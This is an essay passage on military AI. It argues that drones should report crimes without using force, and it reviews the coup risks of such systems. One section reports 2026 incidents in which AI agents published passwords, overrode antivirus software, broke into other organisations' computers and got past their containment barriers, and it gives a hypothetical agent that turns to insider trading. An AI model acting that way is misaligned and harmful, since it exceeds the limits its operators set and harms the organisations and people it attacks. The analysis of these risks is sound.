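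A drone should therefore report a suspected crime and refuse to take part in it, but it should not use force against soldiers. This rule could let people die in a case like My Lai, where minutes mattered and a threat of force protected civilians. Immediate reporting could save some of them, since a senior officer who learns of the killing can order it to stop, as one did after Thompson's report. The report also needs to reach somebody outside the chain of command. The army at first covered up My Lai, and commanders could easily have lost a recording that only they held. An office like Germany's parliamentary commissioner could receive a copy.

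Another reason not to build a machine that can shoot soldiers for breaking a rule is that it could enforce any rule its controllers chose. A president attempting a self-coup could use it to threaten soldiers who refused to fire on a crowd. Probasco and Jang see signs that leaders in Russia and China might use technical systems to avoid relying on junior soldiers' judgement.

### AI agents that go beyond their instructions

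All these designs rely on AI systems staying within the limits people set, but some advanced agents broke such limits in 2026. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites a March Guardian report on a laboratory test in which agents published passwords and overrode antivirus software. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests.

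An agent can behave like this without a political aim or an order to do so. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make money, and the agent turns to insider trading because the instruction did not rule it out. An army could have the same problem with an agent told to keep a supply route open or find an enemy's weaknesses. Written limits are evidently not enough to guarantee that an agent will stay within them.

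The incidents are much weaker evidence that military AI would take part in a coup. None of the agents showed a secret loyalty to a leader or tried to take over a government. The companies were testing how well the agents could attack computers, and had set up some of the tests badly, so the agents had tools and opportunities that a target-recognition program inside a drone lacks. Testers also look for failures, so the number they find doesn't measure how often a weapon would fail in use.

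Software agents that plan operations or handle messages on military networks are more like the ones in the tests. An army can reduce the risk from these agents by putting limits outside the model, for example by giving a planning agent no way to send orders to weapons. Such a barrier could still hold if the agent's training failed, but some of the agents in the 2026 tests got past the barriers around them.
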